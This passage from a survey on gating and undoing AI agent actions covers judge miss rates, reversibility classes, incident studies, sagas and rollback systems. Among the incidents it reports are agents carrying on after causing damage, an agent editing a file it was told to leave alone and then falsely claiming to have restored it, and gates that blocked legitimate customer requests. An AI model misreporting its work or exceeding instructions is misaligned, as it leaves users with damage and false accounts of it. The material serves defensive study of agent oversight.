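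For the telecom part of τ²-bench, JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early. The table shows, for some of the agents, the share of tasks each solved in all three runs.

| Setting and agent | Without JevAct | With JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Airline, gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| Telecom, GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% |
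| Telecom, Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| Telecom, Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% |

All eight agents improved on telecom tasks, where the usual failure was handing the customer over to a human before trying every fix. But the gain disappeared (a change of −1.8 percentage points) when gpt-oss-120b simulated the customer instead of GPT-4.1. On airline tasks, where the check concerns forbidden changes, four of six agents improved and two got worse.

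For the airline, most of the improvement seems to have come from the ordinary programs. In a single run of 50 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50 percent without JevAct, 57.1 percent with the model's questions alone, 68 percent with the programs alone and 72 percent with both. Sending every change back once, even if nothing was wrong with it, left GPT-4.1 at 50 percent. But in a separate test with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, an automatic second look helped as much as the full system.

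The study also tested the judge on 260 labelled airline calls, 101 of them wrong. At the 5 percent setting, Kev-27B's answers to the questions alone flagged 32 of the wrong calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones, a miss rate of 68 percent and a false-block rate of about 1 percent. Some of these misses result from a poorly chosen threshold. When the input was short, a smaller version of the judge caught 8 of 69 wrong calls at 5 percent and 16 at 10 percent, with no false alarms at either setting. No threshold could catch some of the others, because 42 of the 101 wrong calls violated none of the compiled questions. Those questions covered the airline's policy, and a change can comply with the policy without being what the customer asked for.

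JevAct also lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked after sending a change back twice. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it means JevAct cannot guarantee that the agent will follow any rule, even one that JevAct's programs check perfectly.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

With error rates like these, a company might reasonably ask whether to block actions at all. A long tradition in computer security holds that it often shouldn't. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, points out that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of refusing it. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline arrives early, finds the printer settings broken and can't reach the administrator. Employees normally shouldn't edit those settings, but in this case refusing access means a missed deadline.

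Povey divides actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous. An ordinary system allows only the legitimate ones. An *optimistic* system also allows the questionable ones, records them, and lets an administrator reverse them later. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs.

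The computer scientist Butler Lampson gave a blunter version in a talk at a celebration of Schneider's 60th birthday. Microsoft's *Retroactive security (slides)* opens with "Access control doesn't work" and argues for focusing on what happened rather than the many things that might happen. Microsoft Research's *Retroactive Security* (2011) gives the financial system as an example of security that already works this way.

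In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language-model agents and called it *post-facto validation*. The agent acts, then a person looks at the result and keeps or undoes it. Patil and colleagues argue that this is often much easier than approving a proposal, because people find it hard to predict what code will do. If the office assistant writes a script to rename 400 invoices, a bookkeeper may not be able to read the script but can easily look at the folder afterwards. The result also shows things nobody knew beforehand, such as that the "temporary" folder held shared files.

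Some results are harder to judge than the process behind them. Patil and colleagues say that tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but that checking the process might be better for an audit report. A report can look fine even if nobody examined the accounts. They also note that feedback on an agent's work may arrive after other work already depends on the mistake.

Both proposals still need a decision before the action. Povey's rules allow an optimistic action only if someone has certified a way to return the data to a valid state, and the system continues to block dangerous actions. Patil and colleagues limit the agent's permissions where undo isn't available, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. The decision in both cases is whether a mistake could be reversed, which can be easier to judge than whether the action is a mistake.

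Povey expects optimistic security to suit collaborative and urgent work such as health care better than accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit. It also relies on users who mostly behave well and rarely need questionable access. An AI agent can take thousands of actions a day, and it is not clear that the threat of punishment would deter it. Reversal can also be incomplete. If a user briefly loosens the permissions on the password file, an administrator can restore them but cannot know what the user did in the meantime.

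Recent evidence supports acting first where undo works. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), agents that could return to an earlier state and keep what they had learned completed 76.75 percent of their tasks. Agents that only reflected on a mistake could not repair the state it had left behind. Newer systems extend rollback beyond the agent's own computer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that records a compensating action for each remote change, which helps only if that action exists and succeeds. In research on agents with lasting memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo effects in the outside world in even fewer.

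### Comparing the expected losses

Consider 1,000 actions, one of which violates a rule and causes a loss $L$ if nobody prevents or repairs it. Let $m$ be the gate's miss rate, $f$ its false-block rate and $c$ the cost of one false block. For checking afterwards, let $d$ be the share of violations that someone detects and $r$ the share of the loss that is then recoverable. The expected costs are

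$$C_{\text{gate}} = mL + 999\,fc, \qquad C_{\text{after}} = L\,(1-dr).$$

The gate leads to losses when it misses a violation or blocks a compliant action. Checking afterwards leads to losses when nobody detects a violation or nobody can repair the damage. The table uses invented numbers: a violation can cause a loss of 10,000, the gate misses 10 percent of violations and blocks 2 percent of compliant actions at a loss of 5 each, and checking afterwards detects 95 percent of violations.

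| Approach | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.10 × 10,000 + 999 × 0.02 × 5 | about 1,100 |
| Checking afterwards, 60% recoverable | 10,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.60) | 4,300 |
| Checking afterwards, 99% recoverable | 10,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) | 595 |

Setting the two costs equal gives the recoverable share at which they break even:

$$r^{*}=\frac{1-m-999\,fc/L}{d}\approx 0.94.$$

Checking afterwards is cheaper than this gate when recoverability is above about 94 percent. If nothing is recoverable, checking afterwards costs the full 10,000 however good the detection is. If detection falls below about 89 percent, checking afterwards can't be cheaper than this gate, even if everything is recoverable.

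When losses are small, the gate can cost more than it saves. If the violation costs 100 instead of 10,000, the gate's expected cost is about 110, nearly all of it from false blocks, and the company would lose less by doing nothing.

The cost of a false block also determines where the threshold should be. With the error rates that gu-log relays for Claude Code and the same invented costs, the first stage alone would cost about 1,085 and the full pipeline about 1,720. If a false block cost more than about 13 instead of 5, the full pipeline would cost less, even though it misses more than twice as many violations.

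The comparison makes checking afterwards look better than it is because it leaves out the cost of recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has taken an action that it can compensate for but not undo, better planning cannot avoid the cost of compensation. Monitors also raise false alarms, which someone has to investigate. However, the formula favours prevention by ignoring the delay that a gate adds to every action. Expected cost is also a poor guide for a company that could not survive the loss even once.

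Nothing forces a company to choose only one approach. If it checks afterwards for whatever the gate missed, the expected cost is

$$C_{\text{both}} = mL\,(1-dr)+999\,fc,$$

which is about 530 with 60 percent recoverable and 159 with 99 percent, less than either approach alone. This assumes that the later check detects the gate's misses as often as it detects other violations, which is optimistic if the same model does both jobs. *Parallax* (2026) proposes such a combination, with checks before execution and a saved copy of the earlier state in case they fail. For irreversible actions with outside effects, where the saved copy can't help, it recommends human approval.

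A single value of $r$ also hides large differences between actions. The recoverable share may be close to 99 percent for edits to a file with a version history and close to zero for a salary file emailed to a stranger. The office assistant could edit files with a version history freely and have someone review the changes later, while its emails would still have to pass a gate.

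## Which agent actions can be undone

A company that lets its assistant act first and repairs mistakes afterwards has to know in advance which mistakes it could repair. Classifying actions only as "reversible" or "irreversible" is too coarse. If the assistant edits the wrong file, the company can restore the old text from a saved copy. If it pays the wrong supplier, the supplier may return the money minus a bank fee. If it removes a colleague's access to the accounts, only an administrator may be able to restore it. If it emails the salary file to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure once the stranger has read it.

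A better definition of an *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody available can reverse, or compensate for within accepted limits. Whether an action is irreversible then depends on backups, authority, how much loss people will accept, and how much time has passed. The *undo window* is the period after an action in which someone can still reverse its effects. If a bank processes a payment overnight, the window closes that night.

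### Conditions for restoring the earlier state

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration.

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy from before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the assistant overwrites a supplier's bank details. The system's log still shows the old account number, so the first condition holds, and this is the only condition a backup helps with. But if only the finance manager may edit supplier records, the assistant cannot restore the number itself. And if the bank has already sent money to the new account, correcting the record won't return the money.

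### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to build a scale of five classes, R0 to R4. The examples below come from their tests of two common programs. Git records successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite is a small database.

| Class | Meaning | Example tool call | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | `git_diff_staged` lists the changes selected for the next version | Act alone |
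| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | `git_commit` records those changes as a new version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `git_reset` clears the selection of changes | Ask every time |
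| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | `write_query` changes data in a database | Never act alone |

The tests show how the middle classes differ. Deleting a new table usually returns the database to its earlier state, but with one common setting it leaves an empty internal table behind, so `create_table` is R2, not R1. Clearing a selection of changes in Git is harder to reverse because, if the programmer edited a file after selecting it, selecting it again picks up the newer text.

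A call with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4, the irreversible class. The scale measures whether an action can be recovered from, not how much harm it does. An R2 action can hurt someone before it is compensated for, while a harmless email to a customer is R4 because the scale treats any deliberate disclosure to an outsider as irreversible. A person can still approve an R4 action.

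R3 is the least coherent class because it includes both actions that need another person's help to reverse and any change to access rights, credentials or availability. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the label combines two different ideas.

### Why one tool can belong to several classes

A tool's name often doesn't determine its class. The same file-editing tool can overwrite a file or only preview the change, depending on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect and add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. A good rule recognises a narrow form of call that is known to be safe. Checking that a call contains no dangerous words isn't enough, because a database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, may call a function that changes data.

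Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system around the agent. If a company saves a copy of a private file before each edit, it can treat those edits as R1. The system has to confirm that the copy exists before the edit goes ahead, and if the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class. Restoring the copy reverses only the change to that file. It can't reverse a payment that the edit triggered or change the fact that someone has already read the new text.

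Whether an unfinished draft can be recovered after its browser tab is closed can depend on details that a gate may not see. Reopening the tab restored a draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in the tested version of Safari. All three browsers lost a draft in a formatted-text editor. All three restored the text if the page itself saved it after every change. No single class therefore fits "close tab". The test conditions differed somewhat between browsers, so these results don't show which browser is safer.

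The agent's earlier actions can also change an action's class. Waghmare and Sufi include a *session guard*. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. This resembles Schneider's rule against sending after reading, except that it exempts approved destinations and requests approval instead of terminating execution.

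### Where other schemes draw the line

*Revisable by Design* uses four classes. Write $\text{exec}(a)$ for the effect of action $a$ on the outside world and $\text{id}$ for no change at all. An action is *reversible* if it has an inverse that returns the world to its earlier state:

$$\exists a^{-1}:\;\text{exec}(a^{-1})\circ\text{exec}(a)\equiv\text{id}.$$

Some actions have an exact inverse. For example, deleting a newly created file reverses its creation. An action is *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but a later action can leave the world acceptable to the user, as when an agent cancels a ticket for a fee. It is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment. The fourth class, *idempotent*, covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The name is a poor fit because "idempotent" usually means that doing something twice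 has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

The formula is simpler than the three conditions but omits some of what they cover. It requires that an inverse exist, but not that the agent have permission to carry it out. It also doesn't specify whether "the world" includes what other people have learned in the meantime.

The paper then defines a *reversibility ratio* $\rho$, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. It concludes that a run of $n$ actions contains, on average, at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio is based on the tools available, not on how often the agent calls each one. If one of an assistant's ten tools makes payments, the assistant may never call it, or may call it for most of its actions.

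The classes can still save work. In the paper's main experiment, a user changed a request while the agent was partway through it. An agent that went back only as far as the first costly or irreversible action that conflicted with the new request discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that undid everything and started again. Their results were about equally good, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. All the tools were simulated and already classified, whereas a company would have to classify its own.

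### Searching for an inverse before acting

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, a gate can look for a way back each time the agent proposes a change. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of actions $\pi$ that would undo it. Each step $u$ in the sequence receives a score,

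$$
\phi(u)=
\begin{cases}
w & \text{for an exact inverse, or a conditional one whose condition holds},\\
w(1-\ell) & \text{for compensation that leaves a loss } \ell,\\
0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $w$ is the note-writer's confidence that the step works. The whole sequence scores only as much as its weakest step, $\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$, and POLAR blocks the change if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, compensation scores 0.855 and passes. If the agent's changes also include an email to a customer, the score drops to zero.

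The three schemes mostly agree, but they part over email.

| Action | Five-class scale | Four-class scheme | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | R0 | idempotent | no label needed |
| Has an exact inverse | R1 | reversible | exact or conditional inverse |
| Has a remedy that leaves some cost | R2 | compensable | compensation |
| Needs another person for recovery | R3 | no separate class | no separate class |
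| Has no remedy | R4 | irreversible | uses up a resource, or acts outside the system |
| *Sends an email to a customer* | R4 | compensable | acts outside the system |

*Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained a salary file. A gate that treats all outside email as irreversible is safer, though it will require approval for many emails whose mistakes a correction could fix. To avoid those unnecessary approvals, the gate would have to classify emails by their content, and it would sometimes let a harmful email through or block a harmless one.

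Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with six models working for a simulated airline, shop and telecom company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, it fell by 0.24 for gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges in the shop because they have effects outside the system, though customers can have good reasons to request them.

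Even the airline improvement may have nothing to do with the search for inverses. In one variant, POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline's notes contain none, so this variant refused nearly every change, yet it raised the score of one small model by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Each figure has its own baseline and a wide margin of error, but the experiment gives no sign that searching for inverses worked better than refusing changes. The benchmark's scoring also favours caution, as it did in the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues.

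The study never ran the inverse sequences that POLAR found, so it doesn't establish how many of them would have worked. It also doesn't label the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so a higher task score doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented.

### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the other 203, which change something, 115 (57 percent) are in R4. Like the reversibility ratio, this is a share of tools, not of the calls agents make.

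The labels are drafts that the two authors prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, mostly by approving a rating that an AI had proposed. The ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools. Disagreement varies widely by class.

| Original label | Tools rated | Same rating | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
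| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The review's ratings mostly matched the original labels for tools that change nothing and tools whose effects are permanent, but they matched only one of the 31 "restorable" labels. The disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, the second and third conditions for restoration. These disagreements matter in practice because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. But the review can't show which rating is correct, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating the 51 percent match as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement.

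Tool makers already supply some information of this kind. For example, the protocol lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When these marks are translated into the registry's classes, they differ from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The marks cannot express compensation, so they never produce R2. A gate that relied on them would let 20 tools through without the approval that the registry requires, and would require approval for 41 that the registry allows without it.

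### What a gate based on the classes would have stopped

To estimate how such a gate would behave, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, the benchmark that tests agents with hidden instructions. They counted the calls that would have needed a person's approval under different rules. Of the 2,158 runs, 949 contained an attack, and the attack succeeded in 47. They could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

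| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard with the five classes | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard held all 29 identifiable harmful actions, 11 more than the simple rule about writes, but with nine more requests. The 11 additional actions all depend on the choice to treat opening a web page as a possible leak, since loading a page can send data to an outsider. When the guard treated page visits as ordinary reads, it held 18 of the 29, the same as the simple rule.

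The classes also failed to reduce interruptions, which Waghmare and Sufi had hoped they would. Both rules required approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run. Like the old logs Ray criticized, a replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It also cannot show whether the person at the keyboard would have refused. The runs come from a single model that is now well behind the best ones, and Waghmare and Sufi had to decide for themselves how the benchmarks' 106 tools fit their classes.

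### When restoring the past erases later work

An action can meet all three conditions and still be dangerous to undo, because other people may have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit the same file, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. The outcomes were the same for all four versions of the test file.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nothing else changed | Merge the versions |
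|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work disappears | Nothing happens, colleague's work survives | Agent's edit goes, colleague's work survives |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work disappears | Nothing happens, colleague's work survives | Nothing happens, colleague's work survives |

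A check that only compared the file with its saved copy would report success in every row for the first method. A proper test of an undo must check that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. When the undo changes nothing, the mistake stays in the file until a person fixes it.

The same thing happened in the database. The agent added a table, and someone else put a row in it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state, which destroyed the row. In Git, the agent recorded a version, and a contributor recorded another on top of it. The usual undo command steps back one version, so it removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk.

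Some results contradicted the labels. A Git commit is labeled R1, and undoing it worked in the ordinary case. But when the agent committed partway through a merge, the undo restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The R4 label on `write_query` was too pessimistic in some settings. The database makes each change final before the tool returns, so the database's own undo command cannot reverse it. But when the experimenters had saved the old values, they could write them back, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, their procedure kept the newer value.

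These tests used small artificial files and databases chosen to probe particular claims. They show that an undo can fail in these ways, but not how often. The later edits always came before the undo began, so the tests do not cover a colleague saving a file during the undo. The study also did not measure whether real outsiders had seen a change, or whether the classes reduce harm in actual use.

### How often real damage could not be undone

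Laboratory tests can't show how often agents cause irreparable damage, so researchers have turned to public incident reports.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. GitHub supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. In 207 of the 290 reports, an agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated an attack.

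Of the cases whose recoverability was clear from the reports, 40 percent were unrecoverable, 29 percent took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair, for instance from a version history. The unrecoverable cases included personal files without a backup, work a programmer had not yet committed to Git, and leaked passwords. The 207 reports include 49 demonstrated attacks, so the 40 percent does not measure only damage to real users.

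Some users also discovered the harm late, which matters when there is little time to undo it. Among the reports that record when users noticed, 10 percent of users discovered the harm only later and 8 percent were unaware of it. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues respond with a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them.

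A second study, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), covers a wider range of failures. It started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those. The study has no separate category for recoverability. The closest measure is its severity scale, which puts 150 failures (27 percent) at the top level, for "immediate, irreversible harm," and 176 at the next level, for severe but recoverable failures.

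The top level is only a rough guide to irreversibility, because the scale combines the size of the damage with the effort of repairing it. Examples at that level include an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code and another that set up a $375-a-month cloud database for a small set of development data. The developer noticed the database six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. The money was gone, but checking the first month's bill could have prevented most of the loss.

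The reports also give a reason not to trust an agent's claim that it has repaired something. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer told the agent to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and when the developer objected, it falsely claimed to have restored the file.

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched the widest range of sources, 17 kinds in all, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a link and a supporting quotation. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of them. The registry gives no figure for recoverability because its sources too rarely contain the necessary facts.

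The share of records with real harm depends strongly on the choice of sources. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records that describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that come from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Among the 336 records where a generative AI system itself took the action, 24 percent involved real harm. That share rose to 40 percent when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. A single record may also describe anything from one deleted folder to a campaign with thousands of victims.

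None of the three samples can give a rate for all agent use. The two studies of coding agents both rely heavily on GitHub issues and may count some of the same events, so they don't independently confirm each other. More importantly, people choose what to report. Suppose agents cause 1,000 mishaps, 100 of them unrecoverable. If users report half of the unrecoverable ones but only one in twelve of the others, researchers will find 50 unrecoverable mishaps and 75 others, and calculate that 40 percent are unrecoverable when the true share is 10 percent.

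The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because users don't report leaked passwords they never learn about. Even a perfect sample of mishaps would leave out the times an agent deleted the right file or paid the right bill, and a company would need to count those before it could say how risky the next action is.

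## Rollback and compensation

*Rollback* returns a system to a saved earlier state, while *compensation*, such as a refund, makes up for an action without undoing it. Even when a mistake can be reversed, someone has to notice it, find out how far it has spread and repair it in time. If they can, a monitor's alert is useful even though it came after the action.

### From a late verdict to a repair

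Suppose the office assistant misreads an invoice and, at 9:00, replaces a supplier's account number with a wrong one. At 10:00 it submits a €400 payment to the wrong account, which the bank will process at 18:00, and at 10:05 it emails the supplier that the money is on its way. At 11:00 it renames some unrelated files. At 14:00 a daily check compares the account numbers with the suppliers' signed forms and reports a mismatch. Repairing the damage takes five steps, the first of which happens before the mistake.

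1. Capture the state. Before the edit at 9:00, the system saves the old account number. It also logs what each later action reads and writes.
2. Detect the problem. The check raises an alert at 14:00, and by 14:30 an employee has confirmed that the new number is wrong.
3. Find what depended on the bad action. The payment used the wrong number and the email reported the payment, so both need attention. The renamed files can stay as they are.
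4. Restore or compensate. The employee cancels the payment, puts the old number back and sends the supplier a correction.
5. Resume. The assistant carries on from the repaired state with a note about the misread invoice, since it might otherwise misread it again.

The third step is easy here because the log is complete. It gets harder if the assistant has also copied the wrong number into its long-term notes. The survey *Always-On Agents* points out that systems rarely re-examine summaries and plans after a fact they were based on is corrected. If a summary no longer records its sources, nobody can trace which parts came from the bad edit. The company must then either undo everything since 9:00, including the harmless renaming, or risk leaving a wrong copy behind.

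### How long a repair can take

For each effect, the time needed to detect the problem and the time needed to reverse it must together fit in the undo window:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{undo}}.$$

Detection time and the undo window are both measured from when the effect begins, and recovery time is measured from when someone detects the problem. The payment's undo window is eight hours. Detection took four and a half hours and cancelling takes perhaps another half hour, so the employee has about three hours to spare. The email's undo window closed when the supplier read it, so the company can only apologise for it. One mistake can therefore have both reversible and irreversible effects.

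To stop an action in time, a monitor must respond before the effect becomes irreversible. A saved copy or a cancellation period can extend that deadline from seconds to hours, so rollback can make a slow monitor useful.

A company should plan for the slowest likely detection, because the average can meet the deadline for undoing an action even when some cases miss it. A daily check may find a mistake almost 24 hours after it happened. That leaves about a day for repairs if the action can be undone within 48 hours, but a payment that settles overnight may already be final.

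### What rollback promises

Rollback doesn't turn a bad prefix into a good one. Take the rule "no delete before the first confirm" and this run:

pay, delete, restore, confirm, delete

The run breaks the rule at its second step, and a monitor will correctly report "violated" from then on. But if we strike out the first deletion together with the restoration that reversed it, the remaining sequence is "pay, confirm, delete", which complies. Write $\text{net}(\sigma)$ for what remains of a run $\sigma$ after striking out every action that someone reversed, along with the action that reversed it. Prevention and rollback then make different promises:

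$$\text{prevention: } \sigma\in P,\qquad\qquad \text{rollback: } \text{net}(\sigma)\in P.$$

A company that relies on rollback has in effect replaced its rule with a weaker one, such as "a restoration follows every premature deletion within 48 hours". Because this rule has a deadline, it is a safety property, and a monitor can report when a restoration is overdue. But a gate that allows the deletion can't guarantee the restoration, because the restoration may fail and nothing can stop the 48 hours from running out.

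Striking out the pair also assumes that nothing important happened in between. If a colleague couldn't find the invoice while it was missing and paid a late fee, the net run leaves out the fee. So rollback suits only requirements that tolerate a temporary violation. A wrong paragraph in an internal guide usually does little harm in an hour. A wrong salary in the payroll records may do none, unless the payroll runs during that hour. The requirement that no stranger learns the salaries tolerates no violation, however briefly the file was available.

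Compensation is a weaker guarantee than rollback. Its net effect is the same as that of a compliant run, except for some loss that the company has agreed to accept, such as a cancellation fee.

### Sagas and late monitors

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a promise of this kind in *Sagas* (1987). Their problem was the long transaction, a set of database changes that belong together but take hours. If the database locks the data until the last change is done, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem split the long transaction into short ones, $T_1,\dots,T_n$, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction $C_i$ for each $T_i$. The system then guarantees that it will execute one of two sequences,

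$$T_1\,T_2\cdots T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1\cdots T_j\;C_j\cdots C_1,$$

so either the whole job takes effect or the system compensates for every step it completed, starting with the latest.

They illustrate compensation with an airline booking. To cancel a seat, the compensating transaction subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It must not restore the number from before the booking, because other passengers may have booked since, and their reservations would be lost just as the colleague's later edits were when the saved file was restored. Other transactions can also read the results of a step before the system compensates for it, and sagas do not try to undo what those transactions did with them.

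With a saga, the programmer knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so someone has to attach the compensations to its tools, as POLAR's notes do. A compensation may also fail, for instance when a bank refuses to return a payment.

Colombo, Pace and Abela connected compensation to monitoring in *Compensation-Aware Runtime Monitoring* (2010). Making a system wait while a monitor checks each step slows the system down. If the monitor reads the log without making the system wait, the system has already taken further actions by the time the monitor finds a violation. The paper's method uses compensations to undo those actions and return the system to the state in which the violation occurred. The monitor can also switch between making the system wait and letting it run ahead. They applied the method to an industrial system that handles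 financial transactions.

At best, compensation after a late alarm restores the state that a prompt alarm would have left, and even a prompt alarm comes after the violating step. If the assistant emails a salary file to a stranger and then edits ten documents before the alarm, compensation can reverse the edits, but the stranger will still have the file.

### Why the outside world does not roll back

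Research on computer crashes explains where rollback has to end. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson, 2002) reviews this research. In the systems it covers, several programs exchange messages and periodically save their state. After a crash, a program returns to its last saved state.

Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and returns to a state from before it sent the message. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. To make the two consistent, B must roll back too, and so must any program that B has sent messages to in the meantime. In the worst case, this continues until every program is back at the start. This is inconvenient but possible, because every program involved can roll back.

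A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't take back the notes it has handed out. The survey therefore gives a rule for what it calls *output commit*. Before the system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. The system then never has to return to a point before the output, so its state never contradicts what it has already sent.

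This rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. Suppose the system saves the assistant's state before the assistant emails the salary file. After a crash, the system can recover that state, but it can't undo the leak. To prevent a wrong email, the company would also have to check the decision before the email goes out.

Rollback covers only the parties that will return to an earlier state together. Two departments that share a file system can both return to this morning's version. The bank won't undo its records to match, but it may offer a cancellation, which is compensation. The system also has to keep its own copy of incoming messages, because the bank won't resend a confirmation if the assistant rolls back to a point before it arrived.

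### Agents that rewind their own work

Two systems from 2026 apply rollback to agents based on language models, mainly to help them finish long tasks. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's *context* (the text the model works from) and the files in its workspace. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files, adds the note to the context and lets the agent try again.

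They tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden checklist, and after each failed submission the agent learns only the first requirement it has not met. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
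| Start again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rewinding's advantage over starting again was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 83.1 percent with rewinding and 78.7 percent without it.

Restoring an earlier state can work better than repairing the damage, as one task shows. The agent had to fix software for astronomical images and catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged files, which it was supposed to leave alone. The agent at first ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, both with and without the ability to rewind, and overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. The agent that couldn't rewind made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that rewound recovered the originals and kept its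 earlier repairs to the software.

A partial rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's context but not its files, it completed only 43.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.2 percent for the agent that never rolled back. Presumably the restored context described the files as they were before the abandoned attempt changed them. Restoring both the context and the files, but without the note, gave 51.2 percent.

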